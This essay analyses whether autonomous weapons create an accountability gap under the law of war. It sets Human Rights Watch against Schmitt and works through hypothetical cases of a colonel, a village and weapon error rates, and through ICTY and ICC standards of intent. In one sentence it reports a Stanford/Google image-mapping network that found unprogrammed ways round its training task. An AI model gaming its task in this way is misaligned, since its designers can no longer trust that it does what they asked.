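Human Rights Watch conceded part of Schmitt's case in its earlier reply, *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014). It accepted that a commander who intentionally uses a weapon clearly unsuited to its environment could be responsible for the result, as could a programmer who intentionally produces a weapon that will commit war crimes. But it objected that a weapon is more likely to break the law without anyone expecting it to. The weapon might attack when the harm to civilians so obviously outweighs the military gain that any reasonable person would hold back, or it might fire on someone whom any reasonable person would recognise as a civilian.

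Human Rights Watch made a broader claim in *Making the Case*, in December 2016. In 2014, it had written that obstacles "would likely interfere with" accountability for "unforeseeable, unlawful acts". In the later paper, it wrote that they "would prevent" accountability, and it left out the word "unforeseeable". It also dropped the concession about unsuited weapons, and said that people could be directly responsible only if they deployed a weapon intending to commit a crime, or designed it to commit one. Human Rights Watch gave no reason for the change, and the 2014 version is easier to defend.

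Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, which came out between the two replies, hardly engages with Schmitt. It cites him once, in a footnote, for the remark that not every battlespace contains civilians. It mentions unnamed "proponents" who think a programmer or operator could be accountable in certain cases, but the only example it gives is proven criminal intent. That example covers a programmer who means harm but not Schmitt's operator, who uses an unsuitable weapon among civilians without necessarily wanting to kill any of them.

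### A village reported empty

In a hypothetical case, a colonel wants to destroy a group of enemy fighters in a village, and a reconnaissance team reports that the civilians have left. The colonel sends in an autonomous weapon with nobody supervising it. But thirty villagers have since come back to collect their belongings, and the weapon kills two of them.

Suppose first that the colonel knew the weapon could not recognise civilians. The case resembles Schmitt's war crime of indiscriminate attack, except that his operator sends the weapon to a place where civilians and combatants are mixed, and this colonel had a report that they were not. On Schmitt's theory, much therefore depends on the report. If it was an hour old and the weapon searched for only twenty minutes, the decision may have been reasonable. If it was three days old and the colonel knew that families were returning, the colonel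 knowingly took a serious risk. Human Rights Watch's 2014 concession would probably cover the colonel with the old report, but its 2016 wording would not, unless the colonel meant civilians to die.

Now suppose the weapon could recognise civilians, but tests had shown that it got 1 in 50 identifications wrong, and the colonel had read the results. If the weapon assesses each of the thirty villagers once and its errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them for a fighter is about 45%. Real errors would probably cluster, because the same software will tend to misread people carrying the same tools. Schmitt would presumably ask how likely the villagers were to return, and would hold the colonel responsible for recklessness if the colonel had seen a real danger and gone ahead. Human Rights Watch would presumably answer that the colonel did not intend a crime, although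 the test results might count as the alarming information that puts a commander on notice.

Finally, suppose the tests had shown an error in 1 of 5,000 identifications, the report was recent and the colonel had no warning. The chance of misidentifying at least one of thirty villagers would then be about 0.6%. Neither side would convict the colonel, but they would disagree about whether that is acceptable. Schmitt would regard the deaths as an accident, while Human Rights Watch would call them unlawful killings for which nobody is held accountable.

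### Soldier or weapon

The objection that a robot cannot commit a crime does not apply to Schmitt's argument, because the subordinates he describes are human. Human Rights Watch anticipated this point in *Mind the Gap*. It noted that some people prefer to compare the human to an operator using an ordinary weapon, but argued that this "does not change the analysis", because the operator is still unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths.

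This is a good answer in the one-in-5,000 case, but in the one-in-50 case it assumes what a prosecutor would try to disprove, since the colonel had read the test results.

When Human Rights Watch discusses suing manufacturers, it treats the weapon as a machine rather than a soldier. This is reasonable, since product liability courts and war crimes courts decide different questions, but it suggests that the argument for an accountability gap can be made without the soldier analogy. The argument does require an attack that no human foresaw.

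### Judging an attack before it happens

Schmitt and Thurnher's theory relies on a commander judging in advance whether the weapon will perform lawfully. Human Rights Watch objected in 2014 that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. The commander would have to trust the predictions of programmers and manufacturers, who cannot anticipate every situation. When the weapon fired, no human would be deciding whether to continue, change or stop the attack. The 2016 reply added that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, not at the time of deployment.

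The law of war already accepts some judgment in advance, since a crew that launches a cruise missile has to assess proportionality before the missile arrives. But Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive. Nobody is watching the village, so nobody can notice a reason to stop the attack, whereas a patrol might have seen smoke from the chimneys and turned back.

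Judgment at launch is therefore a fair substitute only when little can change before the attack. Schmitt had more or less accepted this in his 2015 post for Just Security.

Moving the judgment earlier also affects who can be guilty. The court can still try the colonel, but the colonel knew much less than a soldier in the village would have known. A soldier who shoots an unarmed villager in daylight from twenty metres will struggle to claim an honest mistake, whereas the colonel, who was nowhere near, can truthfully claim one. Human Rights Watch's examples from 2014 are strongest here, because they are errors that a reasonable human on the spot would not have made.

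Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, defends the existing law by arguing that deploying a weapon that one expects to attack in unforeseeable ways is itself a punishable breach. The legal scholar Timothy McFarland, who also defends the existing law, argues that using the weapon is illegal unless somebody can take the precautions the law requires, and that anyone who can take them has enough control to be accountable.

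Carrie McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, reviewed these arguments and was not persuaded. McDougall, who has represented Australia in negotiations over new war crimes, points out that the law does not require a weapon that never errs, and that no testing programme can cover everything. An army could take every precaution the law requires, and the weapon could still do something nobody predicted. One of McDougall's examples is a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. It developed ways round the task that nobody had programmed. McDougall seems right about the one-in-5,000 case, because McFarland's dilemma leaves out precautions that satisfy the law and then fail.

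### How much the commander has to know

The one-in-50 case depends on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and the answer varies between treaties and courts.

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. Its provision on indiscriminate attacks, which Human Rights Watch quoted in 2014, also requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm.

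The Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "wilfully" in its 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that the word includes recklessness but not mere negligence. On that reading, a court could convict the colonel who knew of the one-in-50 error rate, suspected that villagers were returning and went ahead regardless. But because the colonel was aiming at fighters, the court would have to accept that recklessly exposing civilians to the weapon amounted to attacking them. This was less of a difficulty in the Sarajevo case, where Galić's forces had sniped at and shelled civilians.

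The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a stricter standard, because its statute generally requires intent and knowledge. McDougall explains that a person can meet this requirement by being aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", but the judges who convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga in 2014 took this to mean virtual certainty. Early drafts of the statute included recklessness, but the negotiators left it out of the final text. A 45% chance of killing a civilian is far from virtual certainty, so the ICC would probably acquit the colonel.

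However, McDougall sees a good chance of a conviction for murder or wilful killing if an operator sends a weapon known to be unreliable at identifying civilians into a densely populated area. The Katanga judges also accepted that an indiscriminate attack can sometimes be evidence of intent to attack civilians.

Both sides therefore overstated the law. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that existing mechanisms would bring accountability for recklessness, which is plausible under the Yugoslavia tribunal's Galić judgment but mostly wrong at the ICC. Human Rights Watch insisted on criminal intent, which is close to the ICC's rule but stricter than the tribunal's. National courts may apply still other standards.

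Command responsibility might avoid the problem, because the ICC statute lets judges convict a military commander who "should have known" of subordinates' crimes. The law professor Peter Margulies would extend the doctrine to machines. Commanders would need technical experts on their staff, real-time monitoring, frequent reviews of the weapon's output, and limits on how long and how far it operates. McDougall doubts that this would help, because prosecutors can probably already charge a commander who has really done wrong as a perpetrator, and the extended doctrine would not make other commanders liable. But this argument omits the one-in-50 colonel, whom the ICC probably could not convict as a perpetrator but might convict under a "should have known" test.

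In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako restates the accountability gap and says that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons. But later in the same article, Mako argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects can be liable for war crimes under this doctrine.

### Breaking the law without committing a crime

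A deployment can also be unlawful without being a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A colonel who carelessly relies on a three-day-old report breaches that duty, and the colonel's country is responsible. But carelessness alone would not normally make the colonel a war criminal.

This already happens when people choose the targets. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Magdalena Pacholska (2022) uses the US investigation to show that lawyers commonly treat such an attack as a breach of the rules on both precautions and distinction. The US military disciplined 16 people but did not treat the strike as a war crime, because the crew had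 not known they were attacking a hospital.

Some military lawyers would say the disciplinary action shows that there is no gap, because a commander always answers for every weapon used to superiors, who can reprimand, dismiss or court-martial. Human Rights Watch gives this form of accountability too little attention. But it is not the criminal conviction that Human Rights Watch has in mind, and it gives nobody a reason to punish the colonel who had no warning.

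Pacholska also asks whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. In her example, a defence system at a military base detects villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander approves the attack. In the other, the system fires by itself. Some scholars hold that the army has broken the rule simply because it attacked civilians. Others reply that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intention to do so. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view, including a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

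If that view is correct, the deaths in the one-in-5,000 case may not be unlawful. If so, they would fall outside Human Rights Watch's definition of an accountability gap, which requires unlawful harm. State responsibility would also be harder to establish than Human Rights Watch assumed. The villagers' families might then have no claim under the law of war against anyone, even the government that sent the weapon. Pacholska attributes this difficulty to the existing law on mistakes, not to AI.

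### Honest mistakes by soldiers and machines

In 2023 Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defended autonomous weapons partly on this point. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he honestly mistakes it for an enemy tank is not a war criminal, and neither is the operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller argues that war therefore already has an accountability gap, and that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen it. He expects them to narrow it, because they should eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

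Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, accepts in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and a weapon's error rate on test data may not hold on another battlefield. The same doubt applies to the one-in-50 and one-in-5,000 figures, since the colonel would be relying on tests done elsewhere.

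Bo's other objection is that humans and machines increasingly make mistakes together. The magazine +972 reported that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that marks people as targets, often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. The Lieber Institute article gives a 10% error rate for these AI-generated targets. When an officer approves a wrong target after 20 seconds, it is hard to say whose mistake it was. Bo expects criminal law to rely more on whether people could foresee a risk and whether they failed to supervise. Bo also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. After some aviation accidents, investigators and courts still blamed pilots even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying.

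In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller defended the comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state must show that it does. He concedes that the weapons may never meet this standard in dense cities. But if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' errors do, he sees no moral case against using them. This is a strong argument about whether to use the weapons, but Heller does not return to the question of who should answer for the deaths that remain.

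Whether autonomous weapons widen the accountability gap also depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers in a war wrongly kill 100 civilians, 90 by honest mistake and 10 by murder, while autonomous weapons in the same war would kill 40, all in ways nobody could have foreseen. The deaths for which nobody is guilty fall from 90 to 40, so the gap shrinks by Heller's measure. But the number of murders prosecutors can charge falls from ten to zero, which is closer to what worries Human Rights Watch, though few people would accept 60 more deaths in order to hold ten trials.

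States could try to have both fewer deaths and more trials by creating a new crime, and McDougall discusses several proposals. Neha Jain would punish a commander who authorises a deployment and should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who buy and field the weapons responsible if they could have foreseen the failure. Either proposal might lead to convictions in the one-in-50 case, depending on who had ignored the test results, but neither would in the one-in-5,000 case, because everybody took proper care.

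Hin-Yan Liu's proposal would address an attack nobody foresaw by making it a crime to introduce autonomous weapons at all. Liu compares the weapons to child soldiers, because in that case the law punishes the adults who bring children into a war. McDougall objects that this amounts to a ban. Human Rights Watch had suggested something similar in 2014, when it wrote that a treaty could ban the weapons and make anyone who broke the ban responsible for what the weapons did.

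McDougall concludes that the gap is real in this narrow case but is a poor reason for a ban. If states had to ban everything that might unlawfully kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, they could not send human soldiers to war either. States have to decide whether they can tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution and, if not, whom to make responsible for it. The comparison with soldiers is slightly flawed, though, because courts can at least try soldiers who commit murder.
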